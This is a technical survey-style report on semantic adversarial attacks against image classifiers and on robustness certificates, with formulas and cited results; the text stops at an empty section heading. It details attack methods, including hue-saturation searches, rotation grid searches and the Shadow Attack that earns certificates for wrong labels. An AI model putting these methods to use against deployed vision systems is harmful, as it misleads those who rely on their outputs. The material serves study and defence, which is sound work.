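# Adversarial attacks on semantic image attributes and certified robustness against them

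## Adversarial examples, image attributes and robustness certificates

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For image classifiers, the best-known kind is a photograph with pixel noise that is too faint for a person to notice but makes the model misclassify the picture. In a semantic attack, the attacker instead varies a property that a person could name, such as hair colour, the weather or the camera angle, and looks for a version that the model gets wrong even though the correct answer has not changed. The edit can be easy to see. For example, a face-recognition system should output the same name for a woman after she puts on glasses.

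Alongside the attacks there is a literature on certificates, which are proofs that no edit of a stated kind can change a model's output.

### Classifiers and the norm ball

An image classifier takes an image $x$, a list of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$. Its prediction $F(x)$ is the class with the highest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" when they searched for the smallest change $r$ that would give an image a chosen wrong label $l$:

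$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^n .$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated one. For every network and image they tried, they obtained a near-copy that the network misclassified. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right, while much fainter adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

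Most later work fixes a budget $\epsilon$ in advance and asks whether any change within it fools the model. The images within the budget form a norm ball, which Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, write as

$$B_{p,\epsilon}(x_0)=\{x : \|x-x_0\|_p<\epsilon\}.$$

The subscript $p$ selects the distance. For $p=2$ it is Euclidean, for $p=1$ it is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and for $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single value. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03 lets an attacker change every value by up to about 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

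The norm ball is one part of a threat model, which specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge and allowed actions. A white-box attacker has access to the model's gradients (how its scores respond to each input value), whereas a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs or develops attacks on a substitute model.

Why did this particular limit on the attacker become the standard one? Mostly because it settles the question of the correct label. If the change is small enough, the picture still shows what it showed before, and the label carries over without anyone having to look. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, name this assumption as the motivation, and add that a precise limit yields a measure of robustness that one can, in principle, compute. It also yields a training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning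 Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the true label and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The formula leaves the set $S$ open. Mądry and colleagues filled it with the $\ell_\infty$ ball and left richer notions of similarity to future research.

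The field has largely kept to perturbations within a norm ball. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same rules in well over fifty defence papers. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardized benchmark, describes $\ell_p$ perturbations as the most widely studied, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines adversarial examples by the small norm of the perturbation.

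Gilmer and colleagues thought the norm ball was a poor model of any real attacker. They looked for a practical case in which the attacker needs a change nobody can detect, and found no compelling one. They also pointed out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which a viewer would barely notice, is for most images a large change in every $\ell_p$ distance. Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm ball is "highly limited" but defend it on the ground that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. That seems right, and it makes the norm ball a useful first test, but the argument gives no reason to trust a model that passes.

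### One face, three edits, two meanings of "semantic"

Some classifiers take a photograph of a face and output the person's name. Someone can brighten the photograph, change the hair from black to blond, or add glasses. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a face image as invariant features that carry the identity plus attributes that can vary. Brightness, hair colour and eyeglasses are all semantic attributes, but software edits them in quite different ways.

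Brightness has a formula. To brighten by $b$, add $b$ to every pixel value and cut off whatever leaves the permitted range:

$$x' = \min(\max(x+b,\,0),\,1).$$

With $b=0.1$ the image is only a little lighter, but the change is more than three times the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03. Rotation can also be written as a formula. Rotating by an angle $\delta$ moves the pixel at position $(i,j)$, measured from the centre, to $(i\cos\delta - j\sin\delta,\; i\sin\delta + j\cos\delta)$. The new position seldom falls exactly on the pixel grid, so the software interpolates between neighbouring pixels.

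No such equation exists for adding eyeglasses, because which pixels darken and where the frame casts a shadow depend on the face, the pose and the light. Researchers instead train a neural network on many photographs with and without glasses, and use its output as the edit. Changes of age, or from dry weather to rain, can be made the same way. Changes of hair colour usually are too, because the software first has to locate the hair.

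An early paper, *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019), distinguishes semantic attacks whose parameters are explicitly specified, like a rotation angle, from those whose parameters are implicitly learned by a generative model. The rest of this report calls these formula-defined edits and learned edits, respectively.

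Papers use the word "semantic" inconsistently. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses "semantic transformation" for brightness, contrast, blur, rotation and scaling, all of which are defined by formulas. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) classes brightness and contrast as pixel-level changes and reserves "semantic-level" for rotation, weather filters, artistic styles and changes such as closing the eyes. In *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), a "geometric" perturbation is a move in a generator's latent space, and a "semantic" one flips entries in a list of human-readable concepts that the classifier computes before its final answer. A claim of "semantic robustness" therefore means little unless the reader knows the perturbation set, which is the exact collection of edited images the claim covers.

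Most of the work defines that set in the same way. Let $\phi(x,\alpha)$ be the image produced by applying an edit with setting $\alpha$ to $x$, where $\alpha$ may be an angle, a brightness shift or a value for an eyeglasses attribute. If the attacker may choose any $\alpha$ in a range $S$, the perturbation set is $\{\phi(x,\alpha):\alpha\in S\}$. Mohapatra and colleagues note that the norm ball also fits this definition, with one parameter for every pixel value. For a colour photograph of 112 by 112 pixels, the norm ball has 37,632 parameters, while a brightness shift has one.

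### Generators and latent space

A generator is a neural network that outputs images. The simplest kind turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The space of all codes is the latent space. A generator trained on faces should produce a face from each code and similar faces from nearby codes. To edit an existing photograph, one looks for a code that reproduces it, changes the code slightly and generates a new image. Other generators, written $G(x,a)$, take the photograph $x$ and a list of attribute settings $a$, where one entry controls glasses and another hair colour. The attacks on face classifiers by Joshi and colleagues use this second type, as do the attacks in *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019).

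In an ordinary latent space, moving in an arbitrary direction may change age, pose and background at once. A generator is disentangled if each setting changes only one attribute. For example, increasing the eyeglasses setting adds glasses without changing the hair, jaw or apparent age.

A semantic attack counts as an attack only if the correct answer stays the same, so changing one attribute should leave the others unchanged. If the edit that adds glasses also reshapes the nose, the picture may no longer show the same person, and the classifier's new output would hardly be an error. Joshi and colleagues concede that in practice semantic attributes "cannot be perfectly decoupled". Yuan and colleagues, who want to certify such edits, require continuity as well as independence: an attribute has to change gradually as the latent code moves along its direction. All the edited versions of a photograph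 then lie on one straight segment of the latent space, which is far easier to analyse than a scattered set of images.

Generators have a further flaw that affects claims about a particular photograph. $G(x,a)$ should return $x$ when every attribute is left unchanged, but it often returns only a near-copy, so the learned edit starts from a slightly different image. Qiu and colleagues say that the generator should "ideally" return $x$, and they add a correction step because theirs does not.

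### Attack and certificate

An attack on the face photograph succeeds if $F(\phi(x,\alpha))\neq y$ for at least one setting $\alpha$ in $S$, where $y$ is the correct name. Anyone can verify this by running the model on the resulting image. A certificate is a proof of the opposite, that $F(\phi(x,\alpha))=y$ for every $\alpha$ in $S$.

A failed attack does not prove that every attack would fail. Mohapatra and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries a million evenly spaced rotation angles between 0° and 90°. The model may be right at 30° and at the next angle tested, 30.00009°, but wrong somewhere in between. Random testing has the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. The field's record supports this concern, as Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that three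 papers had shown to be weaker than first reported. Testing can prove robustness when the set of possible changes is finite. For example, an image has a finite number of whole-pixel shifts, so trying them all without finding an error proves that the model is robust to those shifts on that image.

The two kinds of evidence meet in one quantity. For each wrong class $y'$, consider the smallest lead that the correct class has anywhere in the perturbation set $P$:

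$$\mathcal{M}(y,y') = \min_{x'\in P}\; \big[f_y(x')-f_{y'}(x')\big].$$

If this minimum is positive for every $y'$, no image in the set changes the prediction. An attacker who tries particular images can only find an upper bound on the minimum, while a verifier, the program that attempts the proof, computes a lower bound. *SoK* (Li et al.) describes attack as approaching the true robustness from above and verification as approaching it from below. Suppose a model classifies 100 photographs correctly, an attack succeeds on 30 of them and a verifier certifies 55. Then between 55 and 70 of the photographs are robust, with 15 undecided.

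A sound verifier never certifies a case in which an adversarial image exists. A complete verifier certifies every robust case, so if it fails to certify one, an adversarial image must exist. A verifier that computes the minimum exactly is both sound and complete. However, the exact problem is NP-complete even for norm balls, which in practice limits exact methods to small networks. Most verifiers instead compute a lower bound, which is faster. They remain sound but are no longer complete, so when they fail to certify a case, the model may be fragile or the bound may just be loose.

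Certification can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic verifier refuses every non-robust case. A probabilistic one refuses it with at least a stated probability, for instance 99.9%. That figure concerns the luck of the verifier's own random sampling, and it would be a mistake to read it as "99.9% of the edits are safe". Randomized smoothing, which classifies by a vote over many random variations of the input, gives certificates of the probabilistic kind. (Readers who go to the sources should watch the phrase "false positive". In *SoK* it means a fragile case that the verifier certified, and in Yuan and colleagues' paper a robust case that it refused.)

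### The proposals of 2018

Several groups moved away from the norm ball within a few months of each other. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, defined their title phrase by a pair of conditions on the altered image $x^*$:

$$\Omega(x^*)=\Omega(x) \quad\text{and}\quad F(x^*)\neq F(x),$$

where $\Omega$ is the human visual system. The definition contains no distance at all. Since nobody can compute $\Omega$, they substituted an edit that people tolerate, a random shift of hue and saturation across the whole image with brightness held fixed, on the grounds that people name objects by shape more than by colour. A purple frog is still a frog. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the shifts cut the accuracy of the VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. They also tried the model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand norm-ball attacks,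 and its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. These networks are now history, but the second result was the awkward one, because the best defence of the day had bought almost no protection against a change of colour. For the claim that the objects stay recognisable, Hosseini and Poovendran rely on the sample pictures they print.

In May 2018, Song, Shu and colleagues proposed a broader threat model in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They dropped the original photograph, searched a generator's latent space for images of a chosen class that a classifier got wrong, and had people confirm the class. An unrestricted adversarial example only has to look natural and keep its true label. A semantic attack like the one in the face example is narrower, and close to what Gilmer and colleagues call a content-preserving perturbation. The attacker receives a picture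 of a particular person and may change anything as long as it is clearly still that person.

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, then tried to turn the idea into a contest. Defenders would submit a model that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. The model had to label 80% of a set of clean images correctly, so it couldn't abstain on everything. Attackers, with full access to the model, could submit any picture. A single picture that the human labellers unanimously called a bicycle and the model confidently labelled a bird was enough to break the defence, under the rule in Google's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018). The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, later applied unrestricted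 attacks to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

An unrestricted contest needs human judges to check every entry, because there is no original image from which to carry over a label, and Brown and colleagues capped each team at ten entries a day. A certificate covers infinitely many images, so people cannot check them all. It instead needs a set defined in advance, within which the label is assumed to stay the same, such as all rotations of a photograph by up to 30 degrees.

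## Why attribute edits enlarge the set of adversarial images

For attribute edits, a generator supplies such a set. Take a photograph $x$, a generator $G(x,a)$ and the collection $A$ of attribute settings that the attacker may use. The attribute perturbation set is

$$P_A(x)=\{G(x,a): a\in A\}.$$

In the face experiments of Joshi and colleagues, $A$ is a box. Each attribute can take any value between −3 and 3 with one generator, the Fader Network, and between −1 and 1 with the other, AttGAN. These limits are meant to keep the generated faces plausible.

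### Two sets that barely overlap

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values, and the norm ball around it has the same number of dimensions. Joshi and colleagues used at most six attributes at once, which gives an attacker only a six-dimensional set of images. Almost every noise pattern in the norm ball lies outside that set, because no combination of glasses, skin tone and hair colour produces faint speckle.

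The sheet also extends far outside the ball. In Joshi and colleagues' multi-attribute attacks, the largest change to any single pixel value was 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1. That equals 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 29 times the usual budget of 0.03. So neither set contains the other. They overlap only near $x$, where the edit is very slight, and may not overlap even there if the generator reproduces $x$ badly. A proof of robustness within the ball therefore doesn't cover the rest of the sheet. Qiu and colleagues also found that adversarial training against pixel noise gave little protection from their attribute edits.

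A ball large enough to cover the sheet would also contain pictures of other things. A uniformly grey picture, with every value at 0.5, differs from any photograph by at most 0.5 in $\ell_\infty$ distance. A ball of radius 0.87 around a photograph of a frog therefore contains the grey picture, and so does a ball of the same radius around a photograph of a lorry. Whatever label a classifier gives the grey picture, it violates the robustness requirement for at least one of the two photographs.

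### How far a slight brightening moves an image

Euclidean distance runs into the same trouble, and a change of brightness is enough to show it. Add 0.1 to every value of the 224 by 224 photograph. Each value contributes $0.1^2$ to the squared distance, so

$$\|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{150{,}528\times 0.1^2}\approx 38.8 .$$

Pixel values already near white cannot rise by the full amount, so a real photograph changes a little less. A viewer would see a slightly lighter version of the same picture.

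*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two best current approaches to certifying robustness within an $\ell_2$ ball. A Lipschitz network limits how much its score can change per unit of distance to a constant $K$. If the sign of the score $f(x)$ decides between two classes, the predicted class stays the same within radius $|f(x)|/K$, and computing this radius requires no sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this design to two billion parameters. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) instead uses randomized smoothing, cleaning each noisy copy of the image with a diffusion model before classifying it, and trains the classifier on the copies where the cleaning goes most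 wrong.

The table sets their ImageNet results beside the largest uniform brightening that fits inside each radius, in grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

| $\ell_2$ radius | Images correct and certified | Method | Brightening that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues | 0.09 levels |
| 1.0 | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues | 0.7 levels |
| 1.0 | 64% | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.7 levels |
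| 3.0 | 29% | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 2 levels |

The smoothing figures come from 100 images, so each image accounts for one percentage point. The gap is still clear, because a brightening of 0.1 equals 25.5 grey levels, about thirteen times the change that the largest radius in the table allows.

These classifiers may still get nearly all of the lighter photographs right, but the ball certificate cannot prove it. A radius of 38.8 would not be a sensible target, because a ball large enough to include the harmless edit would also include edits that remove the object the classifier is supposed to recognise. The same distance is enough to change every value in a patch of 44 by 44 pixels by half the full range, which could cover a small object. It is better to certify the brightening itself, as a set with one parameter.

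### What the number of attributes does

Each attribute gives an attacker one more direction in which to change an image. To test how much each extra direction helps, Joshi and colleagues built an artificial problem in which they could vary the number of directions $k$ freely. They shrank ten handwritten digits, one of each, to 10 by 10 pixels and made 500 samples by adding random noise to them, so each sample was a point in 100 dimensions. They trained a small two-layer network to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and it reached 99.6% accuracy on test data.

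They then attacked it with two kinds of edit. Both use a matrix $U$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length one, and an attacker who chooses $\delta$:

$$\text{additive: } \tilde x = x+UU^{T}\delta, \qquad \text{multiplicative: } \tilde x = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\delta)\,U^{T}x .$$

The additive attack moves the image along the $k$ directions. The multiplicative attack breaks the image into its components along those directions and rescales each, which roughly imitates what an image-editing network does. Each attack also has a nonlinear version, which sets all negative outputs to zero.

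The network's accuracy fell as $k$ grew. The additive attack did more damage than the multiplicative one at every $k$, and setting negative values to zero weakened both. Joshi and colleagues read this as a general pattern in which more nonlinear edits make weaker attacks, a result they found surprising and left unexplained. The pattern may be narrower, because the multiplicative edit is also linear in $\delta$ for a fixed image. It differs from the additive edit in that it discards everything in the image outside the $k$ directions, so when $k$ is small the attacker cannot leave the image unchanged. Only the versions with zeroed values test nonlinearity, and they may be weaker simply because many different choices of $\delta$ now lead to the same image, which leaves the attacker fewer images to choose from.

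The effect of $k$ has a theorem to go with it, for a much simpler model. The data form two round clouds centred at $\theta^\star$ and $-\theta^\star$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and a linear classifier answers with the sign of $\langle\hat w,x\rangle$, where $\hat w$ has length one. The attacker makes additive edits that change no value by more than $\epsilon$. Call $\beta$ the robust error, meaning the probability that some permitted edit of a random sample gets a wrong answer. Then

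$$\beta\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(\langle\hat w,\theta^\star\rangle-k\,\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\|\hat w^{T}U\|_\infty\,\epsilon\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

provided that the difference inside the brackets is not negative.

The term $\langle\hat w,\theta^\star\rangle$ is the classifier's average margin before any attack. The product after the minus sign is an upper bound on how much an attack can reduce that margin. Its factor $\|\hat w^TU\|_\infty$ measures how strongly the classifier reacts to the most damaging of the $k$ directions. The proof uses the factor $\|U\|_{\infty,1}$ to convert the limit on pixel changes into a limit on movement along the directions. If no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, the absolute movements add up to at most $\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\epsilon$. A larger noise level $\sigma$ loosens the bound.

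Suppose the margin is $3\sigma$. With no attacker, the bound is about 1%. It rises to 14% if the attacker can reduce the margin by $\sigma$, to 61% for a reduction of $2\sigma$, and to 100% for $3\sigma$, at which point it is uninformative.

The formula has $k$, but the commentary beneath it mentions $\sqrt k$. In the supplement to the conference version, Joshi and colleagues print $\sqrt k$ with $\|\hat w^TU\|_\infty$ in the theorem, then finish the proof with $k$. The last step of the proof uses the sum of the absolute entries of $\hat w^TU$, which is at most $k$ times the largest absolute entry, or $\sqrt k$ times the Euclidean length. So $k$ is right for the formula above, and the proof does not support the supplement's $\sqrt k$, which would be right with $\|\hat w^TU\|_2$ in place of $\|\hat w^TU\|_\infty$.

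The bound does not need the separate factor. Since the absolute movements add up to at most $\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\epsilon$, the attacker does best to put all the movement into one direction, and the loss of margin is then at most $\|U\|_{\infty,1}\|\hat w^TU\|_\infty\,\epsilon$. The number of directions still matters, because $\|U\|_{\infty,1}$ can grow when $U$ gains a column. The number of pixels matters too, although Joshi and colleagues present the bound as one that depends on $k$ instead of the image size. For example, if the only direction brightens every value equally, then $\|U\|_{\infty,1}$ for the 224 by 224 photograph is $\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the permitted movement is 38.8, the same distance as before.

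The upper bounds do not prove that semantic adversarial examples exist, although the abstract presents them as doing so, because even an error of zero would satisfy them. Similarly, a bound that rises with $k$ does not prove that the error rises. A simpler argument shows that the robust error cannot fall when the attacker keeps the old directions and gains a new one, because every old edit is still available. Experiments are needed to find out how fast it grows for a deep network and a real image generator, and Joshi and colleagues themselves call their analysis stylized.

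### Certificates for wrong answers

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* that an image edited to leave the ball can still receive a certified radius that is not small, so the radius cannot be relied on to reveal the edit.

Their target was a classifier with randomized smoothing that votes over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the winning class has probability $p_a$ and the runner-up $p_b$, a theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 guarantees the same answer within the radius

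$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)-\Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A more lopsided vote gives a larger radius. The true label appears nowhere in the formula, so a lopsided vote for the wrong class earns a large radius too.

The Shadow Attack looks for an image with that property. It starts from a clean image $x$ and searches for a change $\delta$ that solves

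$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta)-\lambda_c\,C(\delta)-\lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta)-\lambda_s\,\mathrm{Dissim}(\delta).$$

$\delta$ has no size limit in any norm. Instead, three penalties constrain it, each with a weight $\lambda$. $C$ grows with the average change in each colour channel, which discourages a heavy overall tint. $TV$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of $\delta$ to keep it smooth. $\mathrm{Dissim}$ compares the changes to red, green and blue, and when it is small the edit only darkens or lightens. The result resembles soft shading across the photograph. Like an attribute edit, it produces a large pixel distance but only a modest visible change, though it is not quite one because no named setting controls it.

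To attack smoothing, Ghiasi and colleagues set $L$ to reward confidence in a chosen wrong class, averaged over 400 noisy copies of the edited image, and take 300 optimization steps. They repeat the search for every wrong class and keep the strongest result. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes per image, so they tried only ten there. The smoothed classifier labelled an edited image of a black swan as a hook. In another example, the mislabelled image received a certified radius of 0.24, larger than the original's 0.13.

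The averages are more mixed than that example. On CIFAR-10, attacked images had larger mean radii than natural ones at all four noise levels, for instance 0.65 against 0.47 at $\sigma=0.5$. On ImageNet, the means were nearly equal at $\sigma=0.25$, at 0.31 against 0.30, but at $\sigma=1$ the attacked images averaged 0.64 and the natural ones 1.04. The paper's statement that spoofed radii are larger on average holds for CIFAR-10 but hardly at all for ImageNet. Even so, a radius of 0.64 is well within the range for natural images, so a threshold on the radius would not separate the two groups cleanly.

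Deterministic certificates did no better. CROWN-IBP certifies an $\ell_\infty$ ball by carrying upper and lower bounds through a network layer by layer. For nine small CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, an average of 28% of natural images were both correctly labelled and certified. Of the Shadow Attack images, 33% were wrongly labelled and certified.

Every certificate in these experiments is still true. It covers the ball around the image that the classifier received, and every image in that ball does get the same label, but the label is wrong. The clean photograph lies outside the ball. If the smoothed classifier labels the original correctly with radius 0.13 and the edited version wrongly with radius 0.24, the two balls cannot overlap, so the images are at least 0.37 apart. That distance is small, since a uniform brightness shift of a quarter of one grey level moves a 224 by 224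 image that far.

A certificate guarantees that no nearby image changes the classifier's answer. The attack in *Breaking certified defenses* leaves that guarantee intact, but shows that we can't infer from it that the answer is right or that nobody has tampered with the image. Certified accuracy on a test set doesn't rely on this inference, because the evaluator knows the true labels and counts only correct answers, but those labels aren't available when a classifier is deployed. The paper's title is fair if a defence means using a certificate to decide which inputs to trust, but overstated if it means the mathematics behind the certificate.

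### When the edit changes the right answer

All of these results count as classifier failures only if the edited image keeps its true label, so the image classified as a hook must still show a swan. A small norm ball nearly guarantees this label preservation, but attribute edits do not.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing unrestricted attacks with human viewers, makes the condition measurable. Let $h(x)$ be the label that human annotators most often give to image $x$. An edited image $x'$ preserves the label if $h(x')=h(x)$. A survey thus replaces the "human visual system" in Hosseini and Poovendran's definition.

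Some edits change the correct label. If a generator adds forty years to a face and an age classifier changes its answer from young to old, the new answer is correct. Joshi and colleagues avoided this problem by using age edits against a gender classifier and replacing the age edit with a gender edit when they attacked an age classifier. However, they kept chubbiness in the list, and a rounder face may well look younger.

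The moustache, one of the edits in their AttGAN attacks on the gender classifier, is a harder case. Whether a woman's photograph with a generated moustache keeps the label "female" depends on what the label records. If it records a fact about the person photographed, no edit can change it, just as adding glasses can't change someone's name. If it records what a viewer would say on seeing the picture, the moustache may change the answer for many viewers, and the image is then not an adversarial example under the survey definition. The second standard is a fair one for a classifier that receives only pixels. The accuracy figures for attacks that include the moustache therefore mix real errors with an unknown number of defensible answers.

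Fog can hide the information a network needs to answer correctly. Imagine a network that sets a car's steering angle from a camera image. Light fog leaves the road visible and the right angle unchanged, so a large swerve is an error. Fog thick enough to hide the road doesn't change the angle that would follow it, but nobody could work out that angle from the image, and a sensible driver would slow down or stop. At full density, a left bend and a right bend produce the same white image, so no network can be right about both. A fair perturbation set has to exclude fog that hides the road, and whoever defines the set must choose the maximum density.

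### How people check labels

Fazlija and colleagues note that many papers on unrestricted attacks, including those of Joshi and of Hosseini and Poovendran, do not evaluate image quality. Ghiasi and colleagues likewise rely on printed examples. *SCOOTER* sets out how to run a proper study of image quality with human viewers. Participants must first read five colour-blindness plates correctly, because so many attacks work through colour, and then pass a comprehension check. They also face attention checks during the task. With 346 participants, Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks that alter colours and three that use diffusion models. Participants judged the edited images from all six attacks to be more visibly tampered with than real photographs.

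But their participants rated how modified an image looked, not whether it still showed the same subject. Glasses added to a face can be obvious, even badly drawn, without changing who the person is. An edit can also be seamless and still turn the subject into someone else.

One direct way to check whether a generated image has kept its label is to ask people to classify it. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) did this with 364 participants for generated images that had caused misclassifications. Two assessors saw each image and chose one of the ten classes or a rejection option suited to the task, such as "not a handwritten digit" or "not a house number". The study avoided automatic validators because they only measure whether an image resembles the training data. If a generator turned a 1 into a perfect 7, such a validator would accept the image,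 but a human assessor would see that the label had changed.

Such cases will probably become more common as classifiers improve. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an earlier human assessment in which Riccio and Tonella found that failure-causing images are more often invalid when the system under test performs well. An attack keeps the images that the model appears to misclassify. A better model misclassifies fewer valid images, so invalid ones make up a larger share of those the attack keeps. A high success rate against a strong classifier is therefore a reason to check whether the images are valid.

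If a perturbation set has a single setting, such as fog density, people approving the whole set for a certificate can inspect the strongest permitted edit and assume that milder ones are acceptable, provided the picture changes gradually. A box of six attributes has 64 corners, and people would need to inspect them separately for each photograph.

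## Searching over the values of named attributes

An attacker needs only one setting within the allowed ranges that the model gets wrong. How to search for it depends largely on how many numbers define the edit. With two or three, trying values more or less blindly works very well. With six, or with a separate colour for every patch of the picture, blind search takes many more tries, so attackers use the model's gradients instead, though this sometimes fails.

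### Two numbers for colour

The simplest of these searches is the colour attack of Hosseini and Poovendran. It converts an image from red, green and blue into hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, which runs from red at 0 through green and blue back to red at 1. Saturation is the colourfulness of a pixel, with 0 for grey, and value is the largest of its red, green and blue components. The attacker picks one hue shift and one saturation shift for the whole picture:

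$$x_H^*=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad x_S^*=\min(\max(x_S+\delta_S,0),1),\qquad x_V^*=x_V .$$

Shifting every pixel by its own random amount would also leave the value component unchanged, but the image would have visible noise throughout.

The search runs up to $N=1000$ random trials and stops at the first picture that the model gets wrong. Trial $i$, counting from 0, draws $\delta_H$ from the whole hue wheel and $\delta_S$ from the interval between $-i/N$ and $i/N$, so the first trial changes only the hue. Hosseini and Poovendran widen the saturation interval slowly because large saturation shifts make a picture grey or garish. A picture found early has a small saturation shift, though not necessarily the smallest that would work.

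The first trial fooled VGG16 on more than 14% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. The search uses only the model's predicted label. Hosseini and Poovendran also aimed at particular wrong labels and succeeded in 35.4% of cases, so they could push an average picture into about three of the nine wrong classes. Training VGG16 on both shifted and original pictures raised its accuracy under attack from 5.7% to 69.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by nearly four points.

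### Three numbers on a grid

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked with rotations and translations. Their edit $T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta)$ rotates the image by $\theta$ and then shifts it by $\delta u$ pixels one way and $\delta v$ the other. They allowed up to 30° of rotation and shifts of about 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels for CIFAR-10, and looked for the setting with the highest loss:

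$$\max_{\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta}\; L\big(T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\,y\big).$$

They ran this search in three ways. The grid search tries 5 values for each shift and 31 for the angle, which makes $5\times5\times31=775$ versions of each image. The random search draws ten settings and keeps the one on which the model does worst. The gradient search starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the loss, which is possible because the interpolation between pixels is differentiable. The table gives the remaining accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

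| Search | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| 10 random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten guesses did better than 200 gradient steps on all three datasets. With pixel noise, by contrast, gradient methods usually find near-worst images. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift for a few images and saw many separate peaks, most of them low. A search that only climbs stops on whichever peak it starts under. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas with no slope. The angles that fool a network also tend to fall in separate ranges, with correctly classified angles between them. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that having so few parameters makes these problems worse, which seems right because a search with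 three directions has few ways around an obstacle.

The success of random guessing has a simple explanation. If a share $q$ of all permitted settings fools the model on some image, then $m$ independent guesses find at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-q)^m .$$

If $q=20\%$ of the grid points fool the model, ten random guesses will find at least one 89% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues found that a significant fraction of images had at least that share of fooling points, but most had only a few. If just one of the 775 grid points fools the model, ten random guesses will find it about 1% of the time, and only a search of the full grid is sure to find it.

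Hosseini and Poovendran objected that rotation leaves black borders and tilted objects. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether networks failed because the edit pushed part of the object out of the frame. They placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that the edit cut nothing off, and trained networks on such pictures. Accuracy under the grid attack was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10. Training against pixel noise helped very little on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the attack was 6.0%, and on MNIST it lowered accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%.

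A grid search can miss settings between its points. To check this, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) compares the same 775-point grid with a finer grid of 7,500 points. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the finer grid, so 775 points seem to be enough for a good estimate, though testing on either grid does not prove robustness.

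Even 775 model runs per image can be too many for training. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) uses grid search only to test finished models. Engstrom and colleagues did the same, because searching a grid during training would multiply the training time by roughly the number of grid points. They instead trained on the worst of ten random edits per image, which took about six times as long as normal training. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the grid attack to 69%, compared with 59% for a network trained on one random edit per image.

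### A colour for every patch

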